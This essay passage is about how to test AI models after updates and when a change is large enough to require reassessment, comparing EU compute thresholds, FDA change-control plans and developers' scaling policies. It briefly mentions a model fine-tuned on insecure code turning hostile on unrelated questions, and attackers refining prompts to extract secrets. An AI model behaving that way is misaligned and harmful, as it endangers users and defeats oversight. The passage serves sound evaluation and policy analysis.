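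Adding new questions to a test provides more evidence than adding versions of existing ones. Ten versions of 300 questions make 3,000 prompts, but a model that gets one version of a question right may be likely to get the other nine right too. If so, 3,000 correct answers provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests, which is enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, but not below 1 in 1,000.

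Repeating each prompt shows how much the answers vary by chance, but a few repetitions reveal little about rare failures. If a model answers correctly in all five runs of a prompt, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate for that prompt is still about 45 per cent. The runs should also use the same hardware, number format and standing instructions as the public service, because each of these can alter the answers.

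After an update, testers need to repeat the whole set of questions and compare the answers one by one, because gains on some questions can hide losses on others. The set should include subjects that the update was not meant to affect. Tests of programming skill would not have revealed that a model trained on insecure code had begun to give hostile answers to unrelated questions.

All these rates describe ordinary use and don't apply to attackers, who choose prompts to cause failures. If one prompt in a million makes a model reveal a secret, 3,000 random tests will miss it 99.7 per cent of the time, but an attacker who improves a prompt step by step may find it quickly.

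### Rules for deciding when a change is small

Repeating every test after every change is expensive, so regulators and companies need rules about which changes require a new assessment. Any such rule includes a measure of how large a change is, even if only implicitly.

In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission used computing power to define when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties. As a rule of thumb, it does so if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Those duties then cover only the modification. For a model trained with $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the threshold is about $3.3\times10^{24}$.

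There is a good case for a rule like this. A company can work out the figure before it starts, and two people who calculate it will usually agree. A threshold based on behaviour would require extensive testing to find out whether the rule applies, which would be hard on the many small firms that adapt models for a single task. Size is also a reasonable guide on average. In Purushothaman and Perry's telephone switch, changes of more than 500 lines were faulty more than ten times as often as one-line changes.

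But compute is a poor guide to the worst case. The fine-tuning on insecure code used roughly a millionth of the compute needed to reach the threshold, by the earlier estimate. Removing one super weight, or adding three lines to Grok's instructions, takes no training. The threshold is for determining who has legal duties, not who should run tests, so it would be unfair to fault the Commission for failing to predict every change in behaviour, but a modification can fall below the threshold and still cause harm.

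The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI seek approval for changes in advance. Under its December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks, both individually and combined. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company whose software finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, on condition that it still finds at least 95 per cent of the tumours in a fixed test set.

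Under such a plan, whether a change needs a new application depends on the kind of change and the result of a test, not on the change's size. A tiny change outside the plan may need one, while extensive retraining within it may not. This avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, but the manufacturer has to foresee the changes and the ways they could go wrong. That is feasible for a device with one task and a known set of right answers. It would be much harder for a chatbot, whose developer might not think of testing for flattery.

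AI developers have used several triggers for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment if a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or if it had received six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as the amount of computation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models, major changes in how the company made an existing model available, and incremental updates that brought an unexpectedly large increase in ability.

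OpenAI's last trigger depends on effects, so it can catch a change that uses too little compute to reach a compute threshold. But the company can learn that an increase is unexpectedly large only by testing the update. A rule based on effects therefore needs some tests that run after every change, however small.

How much a size threshold misses depends on how many small changes there are. In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 small changes and 200 large ones, the large ones caused two of the ten serious failures. If the company reviews only the large changes, it examines 0.2 per cent of its changes and has a chance to prevent 20 per cent of its failures. This is a good use of reviewers' time, but it leaves eight failures to other safeguards. The company could prevent some of those by running a short set of automatic tests after every change and using size only to decide which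 changes also get a full review.
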